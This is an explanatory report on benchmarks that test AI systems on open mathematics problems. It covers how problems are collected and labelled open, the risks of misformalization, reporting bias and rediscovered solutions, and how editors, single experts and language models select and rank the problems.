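# Benchmarks of AI on Open Research Problems: How Problems Are Selected and Ranked, and How Rankings Can Mislead

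## Open problems as tests of AI, and the two kinds of ranking

An open problem in mathematics is a precisely stated question to which nobody knows a complete answer at a given date. Some are famous, such as the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann put it forward in 1859, and it remained unproved for more than 160 years (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). Most open problems are far less well known. The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of questions, some central to whole fields and some that hardly anyone ever tried. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began to catalogue them on a public website in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the catalogue held 1,217 problems at the start of September 2026, of which 652 remained unsolved. Epoch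 AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, is one of several groups that now turn such problems into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that evaluators use to compare AI systems.

### What AI had solved by December 2026

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's claim about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists both among recent cases of AI solving open problems.

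Larger results followed in the autumn. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) notes that on 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with internal Claude models. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

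AI systems still fail on most of the hard problems people give them. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and got results on 372. In Epoch AI's September test, the best of five models resolved two of 68 difficult Erdős problems.

### Why evaluators moved to open problems

In an ordinary mathematics benchmark, the evaluator compares the AI's answers with known ones. AI systems quickly outgrew such benchmarks. According to the *FrontierMath* page that introduced Epoch AI's first benchmark of unsolved problems, high-school mathematics still challenged them in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 they were solving problems meant to be solvable only by top human experts. Another problem is that if a known answer, or something close to it, appears in a model's training text, the model may reproduce it, and the evaluator cannot easily tell this from reasoning.

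One reason to test AI on open problems is that they have no complete solution to memorize. Adamczewski and Bloom give a second reason, which they consider more fundamental: success on an open problem is itself a contribution to mathematics, so the test directly measures what people want to know, which is whether AI can extend a research field.

The First Proof project offers a middle way by collecting research problems that working mathematicians have solved but never posted online. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay from a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, describes the project's second batch. Expert referees judged solutions from four AI systems to ten problems, and seven of the problems received at least one passing solution. Such problems certainly have solutions, and their difficulty is roughly known. But there are few of them, they may already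 be too easy, and referees must judge the solutions from every new system.

Open problems have the opposite weakness, which is that nobody knows the answers. An evaluator therefore can't grade a solution by comparing it with a known answer and has to check it some other way.

One kind of check is a verifier, a program that tests whether a proposed mathematical object meets a problem's requirements. It suits problems whose solution, such as a graph or a polynomial with certain properties, is hard to find but easy to check. Erdős problem 647 asks whether there is a number n greater than 24 such that every smaller number m, added to the count of its own divisors, comes to at most n + 2. The number 24 itself has this property. A short program could test any reasonable candidate above 24, but if no such number exists, only a proof can settle the problem.

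For proofs, evaluators use the proof assistant Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, and its users have since built Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can cite. Every proof has to pass a small trusted component called the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recommends also running several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others.

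Lean can check a proof, but it cannot check that the formal statement means what the mathematician had in mind. A statement that doesn't is a misformalization. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. If someone wrote this in Lean for all natural numbers a, b and c, Lean would accept the statement as well-formed. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A one-line disproof would pass every check but have no bearing on the theorem. To rule out a misformalization of the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities took the version already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

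### What announced solutions leave out

A correct proof of an open problem shows that an AI system can solve such a problem at least once. It is much weaker evidence of how often the system can do so, how much it costs, or how much help it needs. Tao complains that most public evidence on AI in mathematics does not come from controlled conditions, and Adamczewski and Bloom sort his complaint into four shortcomings.

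He begins with reporting bias, the tendency of developers to announce successes but not failures. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems and put the cost of each below $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without result. If OpenAI had tried only those ten, its success rate would be 100%. If it had tried 400 at the same price, the rate would be 2.5%, and each solution would have cost about $80,000 with the failed attempts included.

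Even when developers name the problem, they often leave out the number of attempts and the computing power behind a result. Human guidance can also be hidden. A mathematician who writes the prompts, picks out the promising lines and discards the rest may be steering the search without anyone outside knowing it. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs in OpenAI's October release came with the prompts that produced them.

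The fourth shortcoming Tao identifies is overlap with earlier literature. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from "open" to "solved", but Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that people had solved some of these years before and that the change only recorded the rediscovery. A model may likewise present as new a solution it has in effect read. Adamczewski and Bloom treat this as a matter of degree, ranging from repeating a published solution to recombining known techniques in a new way, which is also how much human research proceeds.

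They add a fifth point, that nobody compares different models on the same problems. When two companies' models prove different conjectures, a reader learns little about which model is stronger or whether last year's models could have done as well.

Fixing the list of problems in advance addresses most of these difficulties. The evaluator publishes the list before the test and reports the result on every problem, including failures, so readers can calculate the success rate. Each system gets the same budget (in FrontierMath Erdős, $300 and 72 hours of working time per problem) and runs in the same software with no human help. Since all the systems face the same problems, their scores are comparable.

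No testing procedure removes overlap with the literature. Choosing open problems protects against it, but only until somebody publishes a solution, because later models may train on that solution. Adamczewski and Bloom propose dropping every problem whose solution appeared before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. That seems sound, but the list shrinks as AI improves, and the problems dropped first are the ones that best separated the earlier models. A success rate also depends on the list of problems. Results on 372 of 4,000 problems give a rate of about 9%, and results on two of 68 give 3%, but these rates don't show which system is better because the problems, budgets and standards of proof differ.

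### Ranking problems and ranking AI systems

Discussions of these benchmarks involve two kinds of ranking that people easily confuse. One ranks problems based on opinion, usually about their importance or difficulty. The other ranks AI systems by the number of problems they have solved, ideally counting only solutions that have passed a check.

Leech and colleagues combine the two kinds of ranking when they write that the October release's apparent proofs cover 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics. The 90 is a count of what one system did, but the "top 500" comes from ProofAtlas, a website that used AI models to rank the problems, as Leech and colleagues note. Even if Lean accepted all 90 proofs, that would not show that ProofAtlas had chosen the right 500 problems.

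Mistakes in ranking problems carry over into the ranking of systems. Suppose one system solves eight obscure problems and another solves a single conjecture on which a whole field depends. The first system solved more problems, but the second may rank higher if the evaluator weights problems by importance, depending on the weights chosen. An unweighted count also depends on judgement, because whoever compiled the list decided which problems were worth including.

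The main reason to have machines rank problems is that there are so many. A direct method is pairwise comparison, in which a judge sees two problems and a criterion, such as which solution would matter more to mathematics, and picks one. With enough of these judgements, a statistical model can produce a single ranking. But the 652 unsolved problems in Bloom's catalogue form 212,226 pairs, far more than any panel of mathematicians would be willing to judge.

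A large language model will answer as many such questions as its user pays for. A language model used to rate or compare items is called an LLM judge. Evaluators also use LLM judges to assess solutions. The benchmark HorizonMath uses one to screen out formulas that hard-code the number they are supposed to derive. An LLM judge's judgment is an opinion, however, and Yates rightly calls a Lean check far more stringent than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

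### Importance, difficulty, tractability and correctness

Importance is how much a solution would matter to mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis is important by any account, since its statement is compact, it has consequences throughout number theory, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof. But importance has no answer key, and even prize money is an ambiguous sign of it. Erdős offered money for many of his problems, and according to Adamczewski and Bloom, the amount reflected how important he thought a problem was, how difficult he thought it was, or both.

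A problem's difficulty is how much effort or how many new ideas its solution needs, and people know it fully only after the problem is solved. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must contain every tree on k points. A tree is a connected graph without closed loops. Over the next six decades mathematicians proved many special cases, but not the full conjecture. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then found a proof that fits in a paragraph. Let the graph have m edges. There are 2m(n − 1)! ways to put all its points in a line and mark one point that shares an edge with the first. An induction shows that this number is at most C(T) + (k − 2)n!, where C(T) is the number of these ways in which the stretch from the first point to the marked one contains a copy of the tree T that starts at the first point. If the graph has no copy of T, then C(T) is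 zero, and rearranging gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, which contradicts the assumption.

So a famous problem can have a short solution. The solution was evidently not easy to find, since the model found it in only one of three attempts, but six decades of failure had suggested that the problem would require much more. Problem 647, the question about the number 24, is far less famous, yet none of the five models in Epoch AI's September test solved it. It is equally hard to foresee how much new theory a problem requires. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* page acknowledges that this will become clear only from studying the solutions.

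Tractability is the estimated chance that a given solver resolves a problem with given resources, so it changes with the solver, the budget and the form in which the evaluator wants the answer. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture takes 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it uses a deep result that Mathlib did not contain. The problem is therefore far more tractable for a system that may submit prose than for one that must submit Lean code on a budget of $300, although the mathematical idea is the same.

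A solution to a very important problem can still be wrong. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers over a sign error; none of the three had come with Lean code. Even when a paper does come with Lean code, the code may not cover its main theorem. Xena counted about 38 results in the release whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of those papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, so readers have to check the rest of the argument some other way to know whether the conjecture holds.

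## Collecting problems and establishing that they are open

Before anyone can rank open problems or test an AI system on them, someone has to collect the problems and check whether they are still open. This takes a lot of work because mathematicians' questions are scattered across thousands of papers, notebooks and workshop reports, and the answers are often in papers that don't mention the question.

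### Where the problems come from

Bloom's catalogue collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom started it for his own use because he kept losing track of the status of individual problems. Erdős had written more than 1,000 papers, and nobody had collected all the problems in them. AI companies took an interest in early 2026, when they saw that a single public list could serve as a benchmark. However, the list reflects one person's interests. Most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other fields, so results on them may overstate the models' mathematical ability in general.

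Research communities also keep lists of open problems. The Kourovka Notebook, now in its 21st edition, collects unsolved problems in group theory. The American Institute of Mathematics publishes questions that participants raise at its workshops. One of these lists opens with "big problems" beyond current methods, such as proving that infinitely many primes have the form n² + 1. The list is explicitly not ordered by importance or difficulty.

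The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is a much larger source. It catalogues sequences of whole numbers, and contributors often add patterns they have noticed in the terms but cannot prove. These conjectures tend to be short and precise, but there may be no record of a serious attempt at them. Left to Solve, a website where people use their own AI agents to work on open problems, lists 57,410 problems from sources including the OEIS, the Erdős problems and the Millennium Prize problems. Of the problems listed, 1,939 already have a statement in Lean.

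Programs can also extract conjectures from new papers. One dataset took 890 conjectures from papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between early February and mid-March 2026, and a small language model labelled whether each was still open. For *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) drew candidate questions from a database derived from the research literature, then manually checked the source papers and later work for answers. They kept 82 problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. The oldest is Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, and one of the newest comes from work first posted in 2025.

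Some groups ask mathematicians for problems directly. Epoch AI, in a call for submissions on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, asks for problems that have no known solution and that at least two professional mathematicians have tried to solve. Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026), in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, found 29 open problems in one branch of algebraic combinatorics by reading the literature and talking to experts. These lists are short because compiling them takes experts' time, but the people who propose the problems know the field and are less likely to have missed an existing solution.

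### What the labels in OpenFrontiers mean

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) brought many of these sources together. Its October 2026 version holds 12,151 records from 62 collections, and 93.4% of the records are in mathematics. Three collections supply about 85% of all records: TheoremDB with 3,909, the AIM workshop lists with 3,470, and ICM Conjectures, drawn from the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians, with 2,898. TheoremDB, a self-described public workspace for machine mathematics, is still in alpha. Bloom's catalogue contributes 634 records, and 47 of the collections contribute 20 or fewer each.

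Yao and colleagues labelled every record by status: 6,162 (50.7%) as open, 5,591 (46.0%) as "unassessed", 354 as partially solved, 41 as solved, 2 as disputed and 1 as withdrawn.

These labels repeat what the source claimed on a recorded date. Yao and colleagues did not check the literature for each record, and they state that nobody has verified that the problems labeled "open" are open. If a source makes no claim about the current status of its problems, the record is labeled "unassessed". Most AIM records are in this group, because a workshop list shows which problems were open on the day of the workshop, and its compilers may never have revisited it.

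This policy seems right for a corpus of this size. If the compilers had treated every unassessed problem as open, they could have described the collection as 97% open, with no evidence for nearly half of it. But the policy leaves users of the corpus to check whether problems are open. The 50.7% figure is the share of records described as open in their sources. The true share could be lower, or it could be higher because many of the unassessed problems may still be unsolved.

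Yao and colleagues also chose not to merge duplicates, to preserve the original problems. Several collections may describe the same conjecture, and one record may contain several questions. The corpus therefore holds 12,151 records but an unknown number of distinct problems, and a famous conjecture can count several times in any percentage. Merging is also risky, because two statements that look equivalent may differ in a condition that matters. For the smaller benchmark built from the corpus and other sources, they did group equivalent forms and direct corollaries, which is feasible for 200 problems that reviewers examine one by one.

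### Answers already in the literature

A problem can be labelled "open" for years after someone has solved it. The best-known case began in autumn 2025 with Erdős problem 339. The problem concerns a set A of natural numbers such that every large enough integer is a sum of at most r elements of A, and it asks whether the sums of exactly r different elements must make up a positive fraction of all integers. Erdős and Ronald Graham posed it in a 100-page paper that contains many other problems and has about 700 citations, so a person looking for an answer would have had to sort through hundreds of papers. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), GPT-5 Pro found a published solution on the first query, given only a screenshot of the problem's web page.

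Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* attributes the search to the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney, who then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI. They used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. In October, Sellke described the ten with full solutions on social media as problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, made a stronger claim, writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

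Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". In a remark quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, he explained that "open" on his site only means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Weil deleted his post. The Decoder concluded that the dispute had overshadowed a useful result, since finding papers in a scattered literature with inconsistent terminology helps mathematicians. Maintainers of problem lists need this kind of search too.

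The papers GPT-5 found were easy to miss. Problem 515 asks whether, for certain functions f of a complex variable, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of every negative power of |f(z)| is finite. A 1980s paper proves a more general result about subharmonic functions, whose value at the centre of a circle is at most their average around it. The paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem and uses different vocabulary, so a keyword search would probably have failed. The answer to problem 1043 is a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper by Christian Pommerenke, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. Even the published review of the 1961 paper doesn't mention the comment.

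The mistake soon happened again. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained with GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved autonomously before any human. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, measured the problem more systematically. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent at Google DeepMind, on all 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's site. An AI verifier passed 212 of the answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians then graded them. They found 13 correct answers to the intended problems, but nine of those problems already had published solutions. Aletheia had found five of these solutions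 in the literature and produced its own arguments for the other four problems, which the team later discovered had already been solved.

That leaves four apparently new results. The team had earlier counted nine, but the number fell as they searched further and consulted outside experts. Every reduction came from finding earlier answers in the literature, not from mathematical errors. The team found it harder to establish that a solution was new than to check that it was correct. Some earlier answers were in places few people would look. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. Marshall Hall had disproved the conjecture in problem 707 with an example he gave in passing in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it.

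The rate of nine false "open" labels in 13 does not apply to the whole list, because Aletheia answered only the problems within its reach, and a problem that someone has already solved, perhaps in a single remark, is more likely to be within reach than one that nobody has solved. Nine false labels among 700 is 1.3%, a minimum because Aletheia surely missed others. Mislabelled problems can be rare in a list and still make up most of those that an AI system solves from it, which matters a great deal for a benchmark whose best scores are a few per cent.

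A model may also reproduce a published proof without anyone noticing. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had wondered for years about a question on error-correcting codes. GPT-5 gave them a proof of a lower bound, and they found a matching upper bound themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his. When they asked GPT-5 Pro about the question again, it cited Alon's paper. Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism". They found no signs of copying in Aletheia's recorded reasoning, but they acknowledge that the model could have learned a solution during training.

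Since the October episode, Bloom, Terence Tao and others have reported on the pages of individual problems when GPT-5 and other models searched for a solution and found none. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls such a report a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in the literature. Tao has also set up a community wiki that tracks AI-assisted results on the Erdős problems. Feng and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that "open" on Bloom's site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. Every such label is therefore provisional, since a better search could find a solution.

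### Unclear and faulty statements

Some problems stay on the list because it is unclear what they ask. Erdős sometimes wrote ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. An AI system may settle a different version, often a much easier one. Of the 200 answers that the Aletheia team could definitely grade, 63 were technically correct, but 50 of those did not answer the question Erdős intended. The most common cause was a technical term with several accepted meanings. Without the conventions on Bloom's site, Aletheia often chose the wrong meaning. The team counted another 12 answers as neither right nor wrong, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

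In other cases the written statement was wrong. Bloom's site had copied problem 75 accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts told the team that Erdős had misstated it in that paper. Aletheia's solution was correct and not trivial, but it solved a problem Erdős had not meant to pose. The maintainer must then decide whether to mark the problem as solved or correct the statement and leave it open. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but they lead to different counts of solved problems.

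Even a clear problem may not fit the labels "open" and "solved". Huschenbeth (2026), in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, points out that the data file behind the Erdős problems has several in-between statuses. Two of them, "verifiable" and "falsifiable", mark problems that a finite example could prove or disprove, such as Problem 647, the question about numbers above 24. The website counts these problems as open and shows them in the same red, so counting only the records marked "open" gives a smaller number than the website's. Other problems are "independent", which means that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove them.

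### What happens when a solved problem looks open

Yao and colleagues measured how much a published solution can change a result. They gave seven AI agents 40 problems that mathematicians or AI systems had solved since the start of 2026, plus ten that were still open. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run code and test its own proofs. Each agent had three hours per problem and had to submit a proof in Lean. In the first condition, the agents had no access to outside sources. In the second, they could search Wikipedia, research papers and a mathematics forum, but only material that was public before 6 January 2026, which excludes the solutions. In the third, they had access to the live web.

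Each agent ran twice in every condition, first until it stopped by itself and then with restarts until time ran out. Without outside sources, the agents solved between 0 and 7 of the 40 problems. With the older literature they solved between 0 and 5, so background reading did not help much. With the live web they solved between 1 and 27. The best agent, GPT-6.1-sol, solved 7 without outside sources and 27 with the live web.

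Most of that increase came from finding the answer online. In 167 of the 181 successes on the live web, the agent had first opened a page with a published solution, and in many cases it could adapt a Lean proof that was already public. For Erdős problem 152, an agent from Google DeepMind had produced such a proof in April 2026. Agents solved that problem in 11 of 14 attempts with the live web and in none of 28 without it. If the 40 problems had still been labeled "open", an evaluator could have credited an agent with as many as 27 new discoveries that it had mostly looked up.

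A model without web access may still have seen a problem's solution in training. Yao and colleagues therefore also report results that exclude problems whose solutions came from the same company's models or appeared before the model's cutoff date. This leaves 15 of the 40 problems for GPT-6.1-sol, which solved four of them without outside sources.

The experiment also suggests that soft certificates are weak evidence, because an agent's failure to produce a solution doesn't show that none exists. Even the best agent with the live web failed on 13 of 40 problems whose solutions were public. Some of these failures may have come from the difficulty of writing the proof in Lean, so the search itself may have failed less often.

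In three of the live-web runs, the checkers accepted a proof of one of the ten open problems. Yao and colleagues report that no agent solved an open problem that lacked a published solution, which suggests that at least one of the ten had already been solved when the agents attempted it. Yet the team had rechecked all 50 problems during the evaluation.

### How lists age

A list of open problems can become outdated soon after it appears. When Feng and colleagues wrote their paper in early 2026, Bloom's catalogue held 1,179 problems, of which 483 were solved. By August the number solved had risen to 565. Two of the 29 open problems that Cainelli and colleagues collected were solved while they were still preparing their paper. A review of an earlier version of the benchmark that accompanies OpenFrontiers moved four problems from the open list to the solved list and kept 26. One of the four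 was whether the number ζ(5), the sum of 1/n⁵ over all positive whole numbers n, is irrational.

The pace also seems to be increasing. The finished benchmark contains 110 problems solved in 2026, 34 from January to June and 76 from July to September. These problems are not a random sample, so the counts don't show how quickly open problems are being solved across mathematics. Still, 41 of the 76 later solutions credit an AI system with the key mathematics, compared with 14 of the 34 earlier ones.

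The 6 October 2026 edition of ProofAtlas' ranked list, *Top 500 Open Math Problems*, has separately dated status notes for only 148 of its 500 entries. ProofAtlas states that these notes are not a fresh literature review of the whole list, and that it does not guarantee entries have been checked since their review dates. OpenAI's October release came out the same day, and Leech and colleagues counted 90 "top 500" problems in it. If those problems are from this edition, nearly a fifth of the list was out of date or in doubt almost immediately.

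An entry on another problem list, *Beat n^3 / 2^{Omega(sqrt(log n))} for All-Pairs Shortest Paths*, classes its problem as open with "confidence: high". The problem is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network. A textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points, and the standard hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower the exponent 3 by any fixed amount. The classification was fair until 5 October, when *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) lowered the exponent to 2.9995 and so refuted the hypothesis.

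The ProofAtlas edition of 6 October still includes "All-Pairs Shortest Paths in Truly Subcubic Time". The edition sorts its 500 entries into five statuses: open (238), open with some subcases solved (243), open with a disputed claim (11), resolution claim under review (6), and on hold with a conditional rank (2). None of these means "solved", so the edition could at most have recorded the new algorithm as a claim under review. Keeping the entry helps somewhat in comparing editions, since ProofAtlas preserves the original ranks of resolved problems, but an evaluator who treated all 500 entries as unsolved would have included one with a published answer.

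Labels can also change because the maintainers change their rules. Until 16 September 2026, Epoch AI marked a problem in its collection as solved by AI only if the system had worked completely autonomously, and marked all other solved problems as solved by humans. On that date it added the label "human + AI" for cases in which AI was instrumental. Counts of problems "solved by humans" from before and after the change may therefore not be comparable.

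One way to keep a list of open problems from going out of date is to state the date on which they were open. Koucký and Rozhoň's *TCS500 benchmark* lists problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026 and keeps them on the list when someone solves them. It gives each problem a probability that a public solution now exists, and labels the problem "likely open" below 10%, "public solution likely" above 90%, and "uncertain" in between. It also records the earliest known solution date. These dates let evaluators filter problems by a model's training date, as Adamczewski and Bloom propose. The claim that a problem was open on 1 January 2026 stays true if someone solves it later, but it could still prove false if an earlier paper turns out to contain a solution that nobody had connected to the problem.

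## Choosing which problems go into the benchmark

An unfiltered list of open problems rarely works as a benchmark. Bloom's catalogue, for example, mixes central questions with forgotten ones, so a score on the full list would be a poor measure of performance on either. Evaluators therefore pick a smaller set. Some have left this choice to an editorial board, others to a single expert or a language model, and each method favours different problems.

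### An editorial board and four tiers

FrontierMath: Open Problems began in early 2026 with a pilot of 14 problems and had grown to 50 by the end of July. Working mathematicians propose the problems. The editors Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt (University of Toronto) and Dan Romik (University of California, Davis) review the proposals for "notability", which roughly means importance. Each accepted problem belongs to one of four tiers, which Epoch AI defines mostly by who would care about a solution.

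| Tier | Definition | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Someone posed the problem at least 10 years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has links to broader questions but is not a priority for any large research programme. | A network that improves the known bound on certain Ramsey numbers (how large a network must be before a given pattern is unavoidable) |
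| Solid result | Solving a problem of this quality would count as a good typical result for a strong researcher in the area, but few people outside the subfield would take much interest. | A family of algebraic surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
| Major advance | The median person working in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably make time to understand the outline of the solution. | A polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form a group called M23 |
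| Breakthrough | The median mathematician in any area would want to know about the result, which could be one of the year's best in all of mathematics. | An algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one, meaning that a single change of crossing unties it |

An outsider could check the conditions for the lowest tier, but the other three tiers depend on a forecast of how mathematicians would react to a solution. When more than one tier seemed plausible, the editors chose the lower one. Epoch AI explains that it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem after someone had solved it, whereas the editors can always point out that a solution was more interesting than expected. This rule makes a success in the upper tiers more credible, but it probably also leaves some underrated problems in the lower tiers.

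In the pilot, the mathematicians who contributed the problems rated how notable each one was. According to Epoch AI, they also estimated how many mathematicians had seriously attempted the problem, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100, and how long the person most capable of solving it would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success. The time estimates ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and the contributors generally warned that these estimates were quite possibly "no better than noise". Epoch AI argues that such a wide range still carries some information. That seems fair when comparing a problem rated at weeks with one rated at years, but not when comparing two problems in neighbouring ranges.

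Contributors propose problems from their own research that they want to see solved, so they may overrate them. Review by a board should reduce this bias, but it doesn't produce agreement. In the commentary that Epoch AI published with the benchmark, Litt writes that he does not care for some of the problems but is willing to defer to specialists. Bloom expects every mathematician to find some of the choices baffling, and would be satisfied if they also thought that others obviously belonged.

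### Problems that a program can check

The board can choose only problems whose solutions a verifier can check. A verifier usually cannot confirm that an object does not exist, so the benchmark favours constructions and counterexamples over general proofs. According to Romik, a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would have met the benchmark's criteria, but a proof would not. He expected AI breakthroughs over the following year to be mostly counterexamples and rare objects.

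The requirement also affects which fields the benchmark covers. Epoch AI acknowledges that the problems lean towards combinatorics and number theory, and that AI may be especially good at problems whose solutions a program can check, in which case progress on the benchmark would overstate progress in the rest of mathematics. Even an important problem with a suitable form can drop out, as the knot problem from the pilot did in July because its verifier was unreliable.

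Some of the problems may have no solution of the required kind. For the pilot, Epoch AI looked for problems that the contributor thought were at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated. It later estimated that the share of unsolvable problems in the benchmark is very likely at least 10% and probably less than 40%, which is between 5 and 20 of the 50 problems. The editors excluded problems where mathematicians agree that the desired object does not exist, but they kept important problems without a consensus. One of these amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a central question about the possible shapes of four-dimensional spaces.

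### One expert's choice

Bloom hoped in his commentary that someone would build a similarly curated benchmark of conjectures stated in Lean. He then chose the problems for one himself, FrontierMath Erdős. He went through the 652 open problems in his catalogue and selected 68 conjectures he considered interesting and difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that a proof or disproof of each conjecture had to interest many people in the field and, if a human had produced it, be worthy of a paper in a high-level journal.

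Bloom had previously criticized using his whole catalogue as a benchmark. Many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and had been forgotten by mathematicians until his website revived them, and the solutions were simple variations on well-known techniques. He made an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture. In August 2026 he estimated that AI had solved roughly three to five Erdős problems that met the standard he was now setting.

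Bloom set no target number of problems and no upper limit on difficulty. His list includes many problems for which Erdős offered no prize and leaves out some open problems with large prizes. When Erdős's wording could mean several different questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, which was usually the hardest.

He also required the problems to be independent, meaning that a solution to one should not immediately give a solution to another, so that a single discovery would not count several times. The one deliberate exception is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks for the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance one have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, unless the usual axioms leave it undecided, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number. A proof of any one would disprove the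 other two, so a system could resolve three of the 68 conjectures with one result, which is more than the best system resolved in the September test.

Problems that are independent in this sense can still depend on the same missing idea. Seven of the 68, about a tenth of the benchmark, concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two different pairs have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 5, 11} is a Sidon set, but {1, 2, 3, 4} isn't, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. One of the seven problems asks how large a Sidon set among the numbers from 1 to N can be. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the list is heavily biased towards topics that both Erdős and Bloom like. They also acknowledge that a single insight into Sidon sets could conceivably answer all seven problems, though they would find this very surprising.

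FrontierMath Erdős does not favour constructions, because a system can prove or disprove each conjecture, and Lean can check a general proof as well as a counterexample. But the benchmark covers only the kinds of mathematics that Erdős cared about, and only problems that can be stated in Lean. It also depends on Bloom's judgement alone. Few people know these problems as well as he does, and he could apply the same standard to all of them, but the list does not show which choices other experts would dispute. Adamczewski and Bloom expect that every mathematician interested in Erdős problems would produce a different list.

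### Language models as selectors

Experts can sort through a few hundred problems, but most don't have time for larger collections. For the benchmark described in *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind started with 2,649 open conjectures from the OEIS, the encyclopedia of integer sequences. They prompted the Gemini model to select 500 that were non-trivial, mathematically interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated theorem-proving. Eight dropped out for technical reasons, leaving 492.

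Two of these instructions strongly affect what the benchmark measures. Excluding famous problems removes many of the conjectures that people have tried hardest to solve. Asking for good candidates for automated proving favors problems that a prover is more likely to solve, so a high success rate partly reflects how well Gemini followed its instructions. Both choices make sense for testing a new proving system, because a team learns little if every attempt fails. But they also make the success rate a worse measure of how AI performs on open problems in general.

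Adamczewski checked how much attention the selected conjectures had received. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the underlying sequence lists no links or references. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures. Asking a model for "mathematically interesting" problems therefore does not guarantee that mathematicians have taken an interest in them. The figures do not show that Gemini chose badly, however, since Sun may have proposed a similar share of the original 2,649. Adamczewski suggests that future projects could ask models to look for conjectures that have received considerable interest.

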